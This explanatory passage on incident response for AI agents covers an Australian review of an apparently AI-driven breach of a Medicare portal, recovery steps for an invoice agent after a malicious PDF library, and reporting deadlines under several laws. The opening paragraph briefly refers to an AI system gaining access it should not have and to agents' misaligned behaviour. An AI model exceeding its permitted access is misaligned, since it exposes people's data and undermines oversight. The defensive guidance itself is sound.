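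OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and for how the company handled it. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also apologised to members of parliament. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, because its procedures worked well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to identify a new sort of incident like this one.

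### Recovering from a compromised component

The invoice company might have to search its own runs in a similar way. Suppose it learns on a Wednesday afternoon that the PDF library version it installed on Monday morning was malicious. The agent has processed about 50 invoices since then. After stopping the agent and saving the evidence, the company has four more tasks.

To find the affected runs, staff check component lists for systems that include the library, then check the log for runs that loaded the bad version. They then trace each run's results, including payments, messages, memory notes and changes to other records. The search should start from the first run that loaded the bad version, which may have happened well before the first odd payment.

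**Revoking credentials.** The company should replace every key and token the library could have reached, even if it has no sign that anyone has used them. Staff need to isolate the affected machines first and create the new credentials on a clean one, because malicious code that is still running could steal them. They also have to cancel refresh tokens and open sessions, which may stay valid after a password change.

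To restore a known good state, it is safer to rebuild the machine from pinned versions than to clean it, because nobody can be sure of finding every altered file. Staff should restore the data from a backup made before Monday morning, then add back later records after checking that they are genuine. They should restore the agent's memory in the same way. They also have to cancel any wrong payments or ask for refunds. Before the agent returns to normal work, it should process the fixed set of test invoices, then perhaps spend a week drafting payments for a person to send.

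The company should tell suppliers if their account details leaked and ask the bank to watch for fraudulent transfers. It should send each notice to a named security contact, and phone if nobody answers. The notice should state what happened, when, which data the library could reach and what the company still doesn't know.

If the PDF library ran in a sandbox with access to only one attachment, and no network or keys, most of this work is reduced to checking 50 invoices for altered text.

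### Legal deadlines for reporting

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

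Both periods are shorter than the four weeks OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach. But California's definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a breach that exposed no medical records might not qualify. A report to a state authority also doesn't ensure that the affected organisation learns of the breach.

Australia may go further. The review recommended that the government consider requiring misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents to be reported within set time limits. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting them created no new duty and set no start date.

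None of these rules is aimed at a company that merely uses an agent to pay its bills. But if the malicious PDF library exposed personal data, the EU's general data protection law would normally require the company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company's contracts with its suppliers and bank may set shorter deadlines, which staff should list in the response plan.
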